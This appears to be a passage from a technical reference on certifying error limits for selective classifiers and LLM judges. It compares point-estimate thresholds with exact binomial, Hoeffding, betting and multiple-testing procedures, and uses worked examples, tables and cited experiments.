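In seven of the nine rows, the classifier had to leave some inputs unanswered to meet the 5% error target, and the point-estimate rule missed the target in 49% to 73% of runs. The rule hardly ever missed in the other two rows, where the classifier could answer everything and still meet the target.

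The misses are most frequent at the strictest target, where the calibration set contains few errors. For the row with the 73% miss rate, this reference calculates that about 70 of the 200 calibration cases score at least λ* and that only three or four of them should be errors. With so few errors expected, the sample has about a 54% chance of passing at λ*. A sample that fails there can still pass at a lower threshold, even though 11% of cases just below λ* are errors, and this raises the expected miss rate to roughly 60%. The remaining difference from 73% is probably luck, since that is the highest of nine rates and each comes from only 100 runs.

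The three certified rules never exceeded the target in any of these runs, although they were allowed to in 10% of them. They were much more cautious than δ required, and they answered fewer cases as a result. With a 30% error rate and a 20% target, the point-estimate rule answered 83.1% of cases and the Clopper–Pearson rule 48.1%. With a 5% target, no certified rule averaged more than 0.8% coverage. Zhou and Wang don't count a miss when a rule answers nothing, so the lack of misses in those rows is no evidence of how good the bounds are, and the rows with substantial coverage are more informative.

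Zhou and Wang also used real detectors. Their image data had 800 real photographs and 700 fakes from seven image generators, and an error was a fake accepted as real. Their machine data had 1,400 sound recordings from seven types of machine, half of them of faulty machines, and an error was a missed fault. They randomly split each dataset in half 50 times. The point-estimate rule exceeded its error limit in 34% to 52% of splits for images and 20% to 68% for machine sounds, depending on the limit and the scoring method.

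Each certified rule exceeded its error limit in at most 2% of these splits. On images with a 20% limit, the Clopper–Pearson rule answered 10.3% of cases, while the point-estimate rule answered 47.2% but exceeded the limit in 44% of splits. With a 40% limit, the Clopper–Pearson rule answered 72.0%. On machine sounds, the certified rules answered almost nothing at limits of 20% or below, because the detectors were weak and half the recordings were faulty.

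### A comparison across models from 2026

The most recent evidence covers many models but only one split per dataset. Messoudi and Mansar (2026), in *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models*, studied models that return a decision score instead of writing text. Such a score might determine whether a message reaches a chatbot or whether a document is discarded from a search. The limit applied to the share of harmful messages among those let through, or of relevant documents among those discarded. This share is a selective risk, where blocking a message or keeping a document counts as abstaining.

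The experiments used six datasets, with 250 to 1,051 calibration cases each, and risk limits from 5% to 50%. One rule, in effect the point-estimate rule, chose the threshold that let through as many harmless messages as possible while keeping the risk on the calibration set within the limit. Its risk on the test set exceeded the limit in 51.7% of the combinations of model, dataset and limit. A rule that used a hypothesis test with δ = 0.10 exceeded the limit in 7.8%.

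The 51.7% is a share of settings, so it doesn't estimate how often one user with one model would miss. The settings also overlap, because every model tested on a dataset used the same calibration cases, and an unusual sample could affect all their results. Some limits were too loose to restrict the system. In one moderation dataset, only 44.4% of the messages were harmful, so a system with a 50% limit could let every message through and still meet it. Such settings lower the overall miss rate, so the rate among the other settings may be higher than 51.7%. Still, the result makes it unlikely that the failures are limited to older judges or synthetic data.

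### What the success rate measures

Nobody can observe the true risk R(λ̂) on real data, so the experiments use the error rate among answered cases in a test set, which has sampling error. With a 10% target, a run whose true risk is 9.8% can have a test error rate of 10.3% and count as a miss. Sampling error can also make a run that missed the target count as a success.

When the target binds, noise in the test set has little effect on the point-estimate rule's measured success rate. The rule's true risk falls on either side of α about equally often, so the noise turns about as many successes into misses as misses into successes. The noise lowers a tested rule's measured success rate more. Suppose the tested rule's true risk is below the target in exactly 90% of runs and varies between runs in a roughly normal way. Its measured success rate is then only about 82% if the test set has as many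 answered cases as the calibration set, and about 89% if it has nine times as many. A tested rule's measured success rate can therefore fall somewhat short of 1 − δ without the rule breaking its guarantee.

The measured error rate is noisiest when the classifier answers few cases. Under the point-estimate rule with a 20% limit, one of Zhou and Wang's machine-sound detectors answered about 23 of 700 test recordings (3.3%), so each extra missed fault added more than four percentage points to the measured error rate. In the synthetic runs with a 10% error rate and a 5% target, the classifier answered more than 4,000 test cases, and the standard deviation of the measured rate was about 0.3 percentage points.

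The limited number of runs also adds uncertainty. If the runs are independent, the number of misses follows a binomial distribution, which gives the intervals below. Zhou and Wang recommend that papers report such intervals with their violation rates.

| Result | Number of runs | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 49% misses (synthetic, 5% target) | 100 | 39% to 59% |
| 73% misses (synthetic, 5% target) | 100 | 63% to 81% |
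| 0% misses (certified rules, synthetic) | 100 | 0% to 3.6% |
| 68% misses (machine sounds, 20% limit) | 50 | 53% to 80% |
| 47.5% successes (GPT-4-turbo, TL;DR) | 1,000 | 44% to 51% |
| 90.8% successes (tested cascade, TL;DR) | 1,000 | 89% to 92% |

Zhou and Wang drew fresh data for every synthetic run, so those intervals can be interpreted in the usual way. The splits of real data all come from one pool of labelled cases, so the calibration sets overlap. In Zhou and Wang's experiments, each calibration set contains half the pool, and any two share about half their cases. In the ChatArena experiment, two calibration sets of 500 share about 48 cases on average. The interval then shows how precisely the researchers measured the success rate for that pool, and another pool of the same size could have a different rate. Running 10,000 splits instead of 1,000 would narrow the interval, but it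 would not show how much the rate varies between pools, because it adds no labelled cases.

Splitting one pool into a calibration set and a test set also links their error rates. If the pool has 100 errors above some threshold and 42 of them land in the calibration set, the other 58 are in the test set. So when the calibration set gets fewer errors than its share, the test set gets more. With an equal split, this makes a miss look roughly twice as large as the change in true risk. In the ChatArena splits, the test set is about nine times as large as the calibration set, so the effect is small.

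### A check on the tested cascade's figures

The success rates of the tested cascade are very close to 90%, the level guaranteed with δ = 0.1, but they are hard to reconcile with the other figures reported for the same experiment. The calculation below is this report's own and follows the experimental design described by Jung and colleagues.

On ChatArena with an 85% target, they report a mean agreement of 85.8%, coverage of 63.2% and a success rate of 91.0%. In a normal distribution, 91% of values lie above the point 1.34 standard deviations below the mean. If agreement varied between runs in a roughly normal way, its standard deviation was therefore

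(85.8 − 85) / 1.34 ≈ 0.6 percentage points.

The calibration set has 500 cases, of which the cascade accepts about 0.632 × 500 = 316. The sampling error in the disagreement rate of 316 cases, when the true rate is 15%, has a standard deviation of

√(0.15 × 0.85 / 316) ≈ 0.020, or 2.0 percentage points.

As explained earlier, the true risk at the chosen threshold should vary by about as much as the sampling error. Using three thresholds barely changes this. The results for each judge's share of the answers are noisier, but the noise partly averages out, so the overall standard deviation is still about 2 points. With a mean of 85.8%, only about 66% of runs would then reach 85%. For 91% of runs to reach it, the mean would have to be about 87.7%.

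The version of the paper submitted to ICLR includes the lowest and highest agreement over the 1,000 runs, so the check doesn't have to rely on a normal distribution. Its mean agreement for ChatArena is slightly different, at 86.2%.

| | TL;DR | ChatArena | Auto-J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target agreement | 90% | 85% | 80% |
| Mean agreement | 90.9% | 86.2% | 82.1% |
| Lowest and highest agreement | 88.6%, 92.4% | 84.3%, 87.3% | 79.3%, 83.3% |
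| Success rate | 90.8% | 91.0% | 90.2% |
| Accepted calibration cases (coverage × set size) | 279 | 316 | 167 |
| Standard deviation expected from sampling error | 1.8 points | 2.0 points | 3.1 points |

In 1,000 draws from a normal distribution, the highest and lowest values are usually about 6.5 standard deviations apart. That would be 13 points for ChatArena, but the reported range is 3.0. It would be about 12 points for TL;DR, where the reported range is 3.8, and about 20 for Auto-J, where the reported range is 4.0.

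The means are also surprisingly close to the targets. With 316 accepted calibration cases, a single threshold can be certified for a disagreement rate of at most 15% at δ = 0.1 only if the binomial test finds no more than 38 disagreements, or 12.0%. A threshold with a true agreement of 85.8% would pass in only about 15% of samples, so most runs should end at a stricter threshold and the mean should be well above 85.8%. The cascade's tests are even harder to pass, because each judge has fewer cases and a third of the error level. By a rough calculation, mean agreement should be around 91%, and nearly every run should meet the target.

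Coarse scores could explain the narrow range, since almost every run might then select the same threshold, but they wouldn't explain why a threshold so close to the target passes the test so often. A larger calibration set would explain both. The figures of 85.8% and 91.0% fit a single test with about 3,500 accepted cases. At 63.2% coverage, though, accepting that many cases would require roughly 5,600 labelled pairs, more than the whole ChatArena set.

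The ICLR submission reports the ranges but doesn't explain them. The paper may leave out a detail of the procedure, such as how the runs were averaged, and the mismatch doesn't show that any particular figure is wrong. Rerunning the experiment and publishing the threshold and agreement of every run would probably resolve the mismatch. Until then, a user with 500 labels can't count on a tested threshold landing within a percentage point of the target.

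The same check isn't possible for the point-estimate rows, because Jung and colleagues report neither a mean nor a range for them. But the success rates in those rows are near one half, which agrees with the derivation. Zhou and Wang found similar or higher miss rates on data they generated independently.

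## Testing one threshold: the exact binomial bound and the labels it needs

The point-estimate rule accepts a threshold if the sample contains no more errors than the target allows. A statistical test sets a stricter limit, chosen so that a threshold whose true risk is too high rarely passes by luck. The simplest case is a single threshold λ that the user fixes before looking at the calibration labels. (Trying several thresholds on the same labels usually needs a correction.)

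### The test

Suppose n calibration cases score at least λ, and k of them are errors. The null hypothesis, which the user hopes to reject, is that R(λ) > α. The p-value is

p = P(Bin(n, α) ≤ k),

the probability of k or fewer errors in n cases if the true risk were exactly α. The user certifies λ if p ≤ δ.

Let k* be the largest number of errors that passes the test. By definition, if the true risk is α, the sample contains k* or fewer errors with probability at most δ. If the true risk is higher, so few errors are even less likely. This holds for every n, so the number of cases above λ can vary between samples.

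With n = 200 and α = δ = 0.10, the test allows 14 errors, whereas the point estimate allows 20. At a true risk of 10%, the probability of 14 or fewer errors is 9.3%, which is below δ, and the probability of 15 or fewer is 14.3%, which is above it.

| True risk at λ | Chance of passing, point estimate (up to 20 errors) | Chance of passing, test (up to 14 errors) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99.9% | 92.2% |
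| 8% | 87.8% | 36.0% |
| 10% | 55.9% | 9.3% |
| 12% | 22.7% | 1.5% |

A threshold with a true risk of exactly 10% still meets the target, but one with a risk of 10.1% would pass almost as often. The 8% row shows that a threshold with a true risk of 8% fails the test in almost two-thirds of samples, even though it meets the target.

The argument holds however the score works, and even without a score, as long as the rule being tested is fixed independently of the labels used to test it. *Risk-Controlled Selective LLM Answering by Pricing Label-Free Checks* (2026) applies the same p-value to 23 schedules of checks on a language model's answers, each of which releases some answers and withholds the rest.

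A user who has no threshold in mind can get one by splitting the calibration set. Baghi (2026), in *Conditional Validity for Adaptive Modality Acquisition*, chooses a threshold on one half by any method, tests it once on the other half, and abstains if the threshold fails. In an experiment on electrocardiograms with α = δ = 0.10, the system answered for 71.2% of patients and disagreed with the cardiologist's diagnosis on 7.4% of them.

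When labels are scarce, splitting them between choosing a threshold and testing it makes the threshold much less likely to pass. Suppose a user has 500 labels, and the chosen threshold has a true risk of 5% and accepts a fifth of cases. Testing on half the labels gives about 50 accepted cases. The threshold passes if at most one is an error, which happens 28% of the time. Testing on all 500 labels would give about 100 accepted cases and allow up to five errors, so the threshold would pass 62% of the time. *Certified by Abstention* (Balaji, 2026) avoids the split by taking candidate thresholds from the data used to train the confidence score.

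### The upper bound that gives the same answer

The same calculation can produce an upper confidence bound on the true risk. Clopper and Pearson published the standard method in 1934. The one-sided version takes the largest risk at which k or fewer errors would still have probability at least δ:

U = max{R : P(Bin(n, R) ≤ k) ≥ δ}.

*COIN* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method for deciding which of a language model's answers to keep, also gives the form that software usually computes. When k < n, U is the 1 − δ quantile of a Beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k.

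Certifying λ when U ≤ α is the same decision as certifying it when p ≤ δ. For a fixed k below n, the probability P(Bin(n, R) ≤ k) falls continuously as R rises, and it equals δ at R = U. The p-value p is this probability at R = α, so p ≤ δ exactly when U ≤ α.

In the example, 14 errors in 200 give a bound of 9.9%, and 15 give 10.5%. A sample with 20 errors, which the point-estimate rule accepts, gives 13.3%. Reporting the bound is more informative than reporting only a pass or a fail, since a threshold that fails with a bound of 10.5% might be good enough for someone who can relax the target slightly.

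Langford (2005) argued in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* that researchers should change how they report classification results and use a bound of this kind, computed on test data.

### The fewest cases that can certify anything

With no errors at all, the p-value is (1 − α)ⁿ, the probability of n right answers in a row at a true risk of α. Certification requires (1 − α)ⁿ ≤ δ, which means

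n ≥ ln(1/δ) / ln(1/(1 − α)).

For α = δ = 0.10, this is 21.9, so the minimum is 22 accepted cases. *When accuracy hides risk* (2026) gives minimums at the same δ of 45 cases for a 5% target and 230 for a 1% target. For small α, the minimum is roughly 2.3/α.

The ten comparisons in the first table of this reference are therefore too few to certify any threshold at 10%. The point-estimate rule chose λ = 0.93 based on three right answers in a row, which would happen 73% of the time even if the true risk were 10%.

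Lowering δ requires far fewer additional labels than lowering α by the same factor. At α = 0.10, lowering δ from 0.10 to 0.01 doubles the minimum number of labelled cases from 22 to 44, and the δ of 0.001 that Geifman and El-Yaniv used raises it to 66. Cutting α by a factor of ten multiplies the minimum by more than ten.

A threshold with fewer accepted cases than the minimum can be ruled out before any testing. *When accuracy hides risk* studies a system that confirms a safety check in surgery, with a separate error limit for each certified group of cases. One set of disputed cases had only 20 members, so a rule that had to certify them at 10% would never confirm anything, however accurate the system was. Messoudi and Mansar drop any threshold with fewer than 25 accepted calibration cases, or fewer than 45 when the target is 5%, before they test the rest.

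With n accepted cases and no errors, the same formula gives 1 − δ^(1/n) as the lowest risk a user can certify. *Do We Need the Largest LLMs for Every Clinical Decision?* (2026) uses a version corrected for 50 candidate thresholds and finds that 1,250 cases can support a target of 1% but not one below about 0.5%.

### What certification costs in labels and coverage

Real samples contain errors, so the minimum is rarely enough. The next table shows how many errors each rule allows at α = δ = 0.10. The last column uses Hoeffding's inequality, a simpler bound discussed below.

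| Accepted cases | Point estimate | Exact binomial test | Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 2 | 0 | cannot pass |
| 50 | 5 | 1 (2.0%) | cannot pass |
| 200 | 20 | 14 (7.0%) | 4 (2.0%) |
| 2,000 | 200 | 182 (9.1%) | 152 (7.6%) |
| 20,000 | 2,000 | 1,945 (9.7%) | 1,848 (9.2%) |

For large n, the empirical risk must be below the target by about 1.28 · √(α(1 − α)/n), where 1.28 is the number of standard deviations that cuts off the lowest tenth of a normal distribution. Quadrupling the number of accepted cases halves this margin.

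That is the margin in the sample. A user planning how many labels to buy also has to allow for an unlucky sample from a good threshold. If the true risk is R, the number of accepted cases that gives a 90% chance of certification at δ = 0.10 is approximately

n ≈ [1.28 · (√(α(1 − α)) + √(R(1 − R))) / (α − R)]².

The number of labels needed depends most on the denominator. Raising the true risk from 8% to 9% halves its distance from the 10% target and roughly quadruples the labels needed. The table gives the number of accepted cases needed at α = 0.10 and the corresponding total labels for the earlier example in which calibrated scores are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.

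| True risk at λ | Accepted cases for a 50% chance of passing | Accepted cases for a 90% chance | λ and coverage in the example | Total labels for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 52 | 187 | 0.90, 20% | about 940 |
| 8% | about 350 | about 1,350 | 0.84, 32% | about 4,200 |
| 9% | about 1,440 | about 5,650 | 0.82, 36% | about 15,700 |

(Error counts are whole numbers, so a few more cases can make things slightly worse. At a true risk of 5%, the chance of passing is 91% with 187 accepted cases and 88% with 198, because both sample sizes allow 13 errors.)

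Someone who knew the true risks would set λ = 0.80 in this example and answer 40% of cases. With about 940 labels, the user can reliably certify a threshold that answers only 20%, and with 15,700 labels, one that answers 36%. Whether the extra 16 percentage points are worth nearly 15,000 more labels depends on the consequences of abstaining and the price of a label. They may be worth it for a judge of chat answers with cheap human annotators, but probably aren't for a system that needs a cardiologist to label each case.

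These calculations assume that λ is fixed and the errors are independent. Correcting for a search over thresholds increases the number of labels needed. Balaji calculates that if 5% of accepted cases are errors, certifying a 10% target takes about 195 labeled accepted cases when the user corrects for 20 thresholds, about 2.3 times as many as without the correction.

### Hoeffding, exact binomial and betting bounds

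Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper bound that anyone can compute on a pocket calculator:

U = R̂ + √(ln(1/δ) / (2n)).

The Hoeffding bound works for any losses between 0 and 1, so its margin has to be wide enough for the most variable ones. Errors that occur 5% or 10% of the time vary much less, so the margin is larger than necessary for them. With 200 accepted cases, a threshold with a true risk of 5% passes the exact binomial test 92% of the time and the Hoeffding test less than 3% of the time.

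The gap is widest at strict targets. With no errors, Hoeffding needs ln(1/δ)/(2α²) cases, while the binomial bound needs roughly ln(1/δ)/α. Zhou and Wang calculate these numbers for their synthetic experiments, where δ is 0.10/200 for each threshold. At a 10% target, Hoeffding needs about 380 error-free cases and the binomial bound needs 73. At a 5% target, they need about 1,520 and 149. With only 200 calibration cases, the Hoeffding rule could not have certified either target even for a perfect detector, which accounts for many of the zeros in its coverage figures.

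The exact test certifies every threshold that Hoeffding's inequality certifies. The inequality says that P(Bin(n, α) ≤ k) is at most exp(−2n(α − k/n)²) when k/n is below α, so when Hoeffding's margin is satisfied, the exact p-value is also at most δ. Wang and colleagues still found that Hoeffding kept more right answers on a test of common-sense questions. With one model and a 25% error limit, it kept 92% of them, 13 percentage points more than the Clopper–Pearson bound did. This happened because they counted a run as keeping no right answers if its test error rate exceeded the limit, and Hoeffding's larger margin makes such runs rarer.

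Betting bounds test whether the true risk could be as high as R by tracking the wealth of an imaginary gambler. The gambler starts with one dollar and bets, case by case, that losses will average less than R. After a loss of x, the gambler's wealth is multiplied by 1 − ν(x − R), where ν is the size of the bet, chosen before seeing the case. If the true risk is R or more, the bets are fair or unfavourable, and the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. R can therefore be ruled out if the wealth reaches 1/δ. The upper bound is the lowest risk ruled out this way.

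With a 10% target and Zhou and Wang's largest permitted bet, ν = 1, each right answer multiplies the wealth by 1.1 and each error multiplies it by 0.1. At δ = 0.10, the gambler needs at least 25 right answers in a row to pass ten dollars, three more than the exact minimum of 22.

For losses that are either zero or one, most of the evidence favours the exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) bound. Zhou and Wang simulated samples of 200 with a true error rate of 10% and δ = 0.05. The average upper bound on the error rate was 18.7% for Hoeffding, 15.6% for betting and 14.3% for Clopper–Pearson. Balaji compared bounds on language models' solutions to school maths problems, using seven models and three confidence signals. Average coverage was 21.1% with Clopper–Pearson, 15.6% with a refined version of Hoeffding and 8.7% with a betting bound. Neither alternative did better than Clopper–Pearson in any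 of the 21 combinations of model and signal.

Balaji points out a theoretical reason for this. By a classical theorem, the binomial test is the most powerful non-randomised test of its size, so no other such test with the same risk of a false certification certifies good thresholds more often. The only slack arises because the number of errors must be a whole number. With 200 cases, the test's risk of a false certification is 9.3%, below the permitted 10%, and another test could in principle use the difference.

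Basu (2026), in *Cross-Domain Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Prediction*, claims instead that the betting bound is provably tighter than Clopper–Pearson. By the theorem, this cannot be true in general for zero-one losses, and Basu's results are mixed. On a set with 134 calibration cases and a 20% limit, betting certified 41.1% coverage and Clopper–Pearson 32.9%. On a larger set with a 1% limit, Clopper–Pearson certified 48.5% and betting 6.0%. Each figure comes from a single split. Basu also limits a different quantity, the share of all cases that the system answers wrongly, which is lower than selective risk whenever the system makes errors and leaves some cases unanswered.

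Betting bounds are useful when a loss can fall between 0 and 1, because the binomial distribution no longer applies. In the running example, several people may judge each pair of summaries, and the loss could be the share who disagree with the model. *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (2021) recommends the betting bound as the best all-round choice for general losses between 0 and 1. In its comparison, a refined Hoeffding bound was more often the tighter of the two for zero-one losses, especially when errors were rare or δ was small.

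### An averaged likelihood ratio

A more recent test comes from *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions*, published in October 2026. For an error rate r below α, the likelihood ratio compares how probable the sample is at r with how probable it is at α. Nobody knows which r to use, so the test averages over all of them:

B = (1/α) ∫₀^α (r/α)ᵏ ((1 − r)/(1 − α))ⁿ⁻ᵏ dr.

Each right answer raises B and each error lowers it. If the true risk is α or more, B's expected value is at most 1, and the probability that B ever exceeds 1/δ as cases accumulate is at most δ. With δ = 0.10, the user can certify the threshold when B passes 10.

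For one threshold and a fixed sample, this test is stricter than the binomial test. With 200 accepted cases and α = 0.10, ten errors give B = 10.9 and eleven give 5.6, so the limit is ten errors, compared with 14 for the binomial test. But the user can check after every new label and stop as soon as the threshold passes. Checking the ordinary binomial p-value that often would give a bad threshold many chances to pass by luck.

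The critical value of 1/δ is also higher than it needs to be, because it allows for an unlimited number of cases. The paper computes the exact probability that B crosses a given value within n cases to set a lower critical value. The paper's main purpose is to make the test valid for every threshold at once, but the proof covers only error rates measured separately within each true class, not selective risk, which pools the classes.

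### When no threshold passes

If the threshold fails the test, the classifier answers nothing. *Symmetry-Aware Likelihood-Orbit Aggregation for Selective Left-Right Claim Verification* (2026) writes this as an infinite threshold and records both coverage and risk as zero. The zero risk is a convention, since the error rate is undefined when no cases are answered. It is a sensible convention because a classifier that answers nothing makes no errors, so the run counts as one in which the guarantee holds.

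This is sometimes the only correct result. In the earlier example of an uninformative score, no threshold meets the target. The point-estimate rule still chose one in at least 70% of runs, whereas a single test at δ = 0.10 would certify one in at most 10% of runs.

A good threshold can still fail the test if there are too few accepted cases. At a 10% target, 15 accepted cases with no errors fail, and so do 100 with 30 errors. The user should probably label more cases in the first situation, but needs a better model, a better score or a looser target in the second. The empirical risk and the number of accepted cases are worth reporting with a failure because they distinguish the two situations.

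The guarantee is also weaker for a user who rarely gets a certificate. It limits how often a calibration run ends in a bad threshold, and runs that certify no threshold count as successes. Balaji shows that if a procedure certifies a threshold in a fraction P of runs, the guarantee only limits the share of certificates that are wrong to δ/P. Suppose the tested threshold has a true risk of 10.1%. It passes in about 9% of samples of 200, which is within the allowed 10%, but all of those certificates are wrong because the true risk is above the target.

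Balaji simulated a less artificial case, with a model that was wrong 16% of the time, a target error rate of 8% and 154 calibration cases. The procedure tested up to 20 thresholds with a correction and issued a certificate in 0.5% of runs. Of those certificates, 52% were wrong, although the true risk typically exceeded the target only slightly, at about 9%. Balaji recommends reporting how often a procedure issues a certificate alongside its coverage, and treating the guarantee as uninformative about issued certificates when that frequency is δ or less.

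## Testing many thresholds without losing the guarantee

The guarantee from a test at error level δ holds only if the user chose the threshold before looking at the calibration labels. Most people would rather try many thresholds on the same labels and keep the lowest one that passes. For any one bad threshold, at most a fraction δ of calibration samples contain few enough errors to let it pass. But different bad thresholds can pass on different samples, so the chance that a search selects a bad threshold can exceed δ.

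Suppose we test 100 thresholds at δ = 0.10, each on a separate sample, and all of them are unsafe, with a true risk just above α. If each has a 10% chance of passing, about ten will pass. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰⁰, or 99.997%.

In practice, candidate thresholds are tested on the same sample, and their accepted sets overlap. A threshold that accepts 200 cases includes all the cases accepted by a stricter threshold, so the two tests tend to agree. The second test still adds some chance of wrongly passing a threshold, but less than an independent test would. Suppose every case has an error probability just above 10%, whatever its confidence, and the user tests every possible threshold, working down from the most confident case. The chance that at least one threshold has passed is about 10% after 22 cases, 17% after 52, 24% after 104 and 30% after 200. With more cases,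 that chance would keep growing, eventually to certainty. (These figures, and the other worked numbers below without a cited source, are this reference's own calculations.)

*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (Brom and Weigang, 2026) compares threshold rules for models that pick one of several options supplied by the caller and give each option a probability. One rule takes the lowest threshold that passes a test based on a Bayesian bound related to the exact binomial bound, without correcting for the number of thresholds tested. Models using this rule answered more cases on average than with a properly corrected procedure in 128 of 190 evaluations and fewer in none, but the rule has no guarantee. The point-estimate rule failed to meet the error guarantee in 147 of the same evaluations, and the corrected procedure failed in none.

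### Dividing δ among the candidates

The Bonferroni correction is the simplest way to keep the guarantee when testing many thresholds. The user lists m candidate thresholds in advance, tests each at level δ/m, and takes the smallest that passes. The proof uses the union bound, the fact that the chance of at least one of several events is no more than the sum of their separate chances. At most m candidates are unsafe, and each of these passes with probability at most δ/m, so the chance that any unsafe one passes is at most δ.

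The union bound holds however the tests depend on each other, so it applies even when the accepted sets overlap. The guarantee covers all the certified thresholds at once, so the user can choose among them by any criterion, even one computed from the calibration labels. But the list of thresholds to test can't depend on those labels. The theorem in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026), for example, covers a finite grid fixed beforehand.

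Correcting for the number of candidate thresholds makes each test stricter. At a 10% target with δ = 0.10, the minimum number of error-free cases rises from 22 to 44 if the threshold is one of 10 candidates, to 66 if it is one of 100, and to 88 if it is one of 1,000. The increase is larger when the sample contains errors. With 200 accepted cases, a test corrected for 100 candidates allows seven errors instead of 14. The correction is usually stricter than necessary because the union bound adds up the unsafe thresholds' chances of passing as if no two ever passed together.

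Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning*. Their system translates a language model's answers to maths problems into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and accepts an answer only if enough of the sampled answers have been formalised and proved. The rule has three cut-offs, which gave 125 combinations to test. With δ = 0.05, a target of 15% and 151 calibration problems, the Bonferroni version certified no combination in any of 20 random partitions of the data.

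The Bonferroni correction had little chance of certifying a combination. At δ/125, a combination needs at least 49 accepted problems even with no errors, and the rules Bourigault and colleagues were looking for accepted only about 32 of the 151 (21%). When they instead chose a combination on a separate labelled set and tested only that one, the minimum fell to 19 accepted problems, and they obtained a certificate in 12 of the 20 partitions. With a better translator, which got far more answers into Lean, Bonferroni succeeded in 17 of the 20.

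### Binary search

Geifman and El-Yaniv's 2017 algorithm, selection with guaranteed risk, is meant to avoid correcting for every candidate threshold. It sorts the m calibration cases by confidence and tests the threshold in the middle. If that threshold passes, the algorithm next tests a lower one, halfway through the remaining range. If it fails, the algorithm tests a stricter one. The search takes k = ⌈log₂ m⌉ steps, and each test uses level δ/k. With 5,000 cases, k is 13, so each test uses level δ/13 instead of δ/5,000.

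(As printed, the algorithm returns the last threshold it tested, together with its upper bound. That last test may have failed, so a user should check that the bound is below the target, or keep the last threshold that passed.)

The saving depends on whether a union bound over 13 steps is enough. Geifman and El-Yaniv bound the chance of a wrong result at each step by δ/k and sum over the steps. This would be valid if the 13 thresholds were fixed in advance, but the algorithm picks each later one from the results of earlier tests on the same labels, and the bound for a fixed threshold does not cover one selected this way. There are two possible thresholds at the second step, four at the third, and thousands by the end. Without further assumptions, a union bound has to count every threshold the search could reach, which means using the Bonferroni correction again.

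The step can be repaired if the thresholds come from a fixed list and the true risk rises as the threshold falls. After a threshold fails, the search tests only stricter ones, so if a safe threshold fails, every later one is safe too. Therefore, before any unsafe threshold passes, every safe threshold tested must have passed and every unsafe one must have failed. These outcomes determine a single search path, which depends on the population and not on the sample. The path contains at most k thresholds, so a union bound over them limits the probability of passing an unsafe threshold to δ.

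Geifman and El-Yaniv claim more than this, since they assume nothing about the confidence score. Their proof has a gap for scores whose risk goes up and down. The gap doesn't show that the algorithm fails in practice, and people still use it. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) applies it, with the same split of δ, to software that identifies molecules from mass spectra.

The main result in 2017 was for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The algorithm guaranteed an error rate of at most 2% with probability 99.9% while answering almost 60% of images. An error meant that the right label was not among the network's five best guesses. The calibration set had about 25,000 images, and on a test set of the same size the network erred on 1.89% of the images it answered.

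Two of the three conference reviewers of Geifman and El-Yaniv's paper asked for a comparison with the point-estimate rule. One of them expected little danger of overfitting with 5,000 calibration images, and the excess error would indeed be small. In the experiment with 5,000 small photographs and a 1% target, the network answered about 3,900, so when the error rate under the point-estimate rule exceeded the target, it would typically do so by about 0.16 percentage points. This would still happen in about half of runs. The same reviewer calculated that with 500 cases and δ = 0.001, the algorithm must reject every case if the target is below 1.8%.

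### Testing in a fixed order

Fixed-sequence testing runs every test at the full level δ. The user orders the candidate thresholds before seeing the calibration labels, usually from strictest to most lenient. They then test the candidates in that order, stop at the first failure, and take the smallest threshold that passed.

It may seem surprising that repeated tests at full strength need no correction. The proof is short:

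1. Let λ⁰ be the first unsafe threshold in the order. (If there is none, no mistake is possible.) The population and the order determine λ⁰, so it doesn't depend on the calibration labels.
2. Every unsafe threshold is either λ⁰ or comes after it. Because the procedure stops at the first failure, it can certify one of them only if λ⁰ passes its own test.
3. λ⁰ is a fixed threshold with a risk above α, so it passes with probability at most δ.

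The chance of certifying any unsafe threshold is therefore at most δ, whether the list has six candidates or a thousand.

The proof does not require the risk to rise as the threshold falls. Thresholds after λ⁰ can be safe, unsafe or a mixture. The order of testing affects only how many of the safe thresholds the procedure finds. If the risk does rise steadily, the safe thresholds come first and the procedure can test them before it reaches an unsafe one. If a range of thresholds near the top is unsafe, the procedure will probably stop there and never reach the safe thresholds below.

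*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) brought this method from clinical trials to machine learning. It treats each setting of a model as a hypothesis to test and works with any correction that limits the chance of even one false certificate, such as Bonferroni or fixed-sequence testing. Its selective classification experiment on ImageNet used 1,001 evenly spaced thresholds from 0 to 1, with α = 0.15 and δ = 0.1. Each of the 100 random splits had 5,000 images for calibration and 45,000 for validation.

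The choice of correction matters with that many candidates. Geifman and El-Yaniv's network answered about 77% of images at a 15% target, which would be about 3,850 of the 5,000. Without correction, a threshold that accepts 3,850 images passes a test at δ = 0.1 if its empirical risk is about 14.3% or less. With Bonferroni, the empirical risk would have to be about 12.9% or less.

### Six thresholds

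In the example with calibrated scores spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, the true risk is (1 − λ)/2, so we can compare the rules with it. Suppose the calibration set has 500 cases, and α and δ are both 0.10. The error counts below are invented, and are somewhat lower than expected at every threshold, but not unusually so.

| λ | Cases accepted | Errors | R̂(λ) | p-value | True risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
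| 0.95 | 50 | 0 | 0% | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| 0.90 | 100 | 3 | 3.0% | 0.8% | 5% |
| 0.85 | 150 | 9 | 6.0% | 6.0% | 7.5% |
| 0.80 | 200 | 16 | 8.0% | 21% | 10% |
| 0.75 | 250 | 25 | 10.0% | 55% | 12.5% |
| 0.70 | 300 | 38 | 12.7% | 94% | 15% |

The point-estimate rule chooses 0.75. The classifier then answers half of all cases, and its true risk is 12.5%.

The Bonferroni correction tests each threshold at a significance level of 0.10/6, or 1.7%. Only 0.95 and 0.90 pass, so the selected threshold is 0.90, with 20% coverage and a true risk of 5%.

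Fixed-sequence testing starts at 0.95. The first three thresholds have p-values below 10% but the fourth doesn't, so the procedure stops there and selects the third, 0.85, which has 30% coverage and a true risk of 7.5%.

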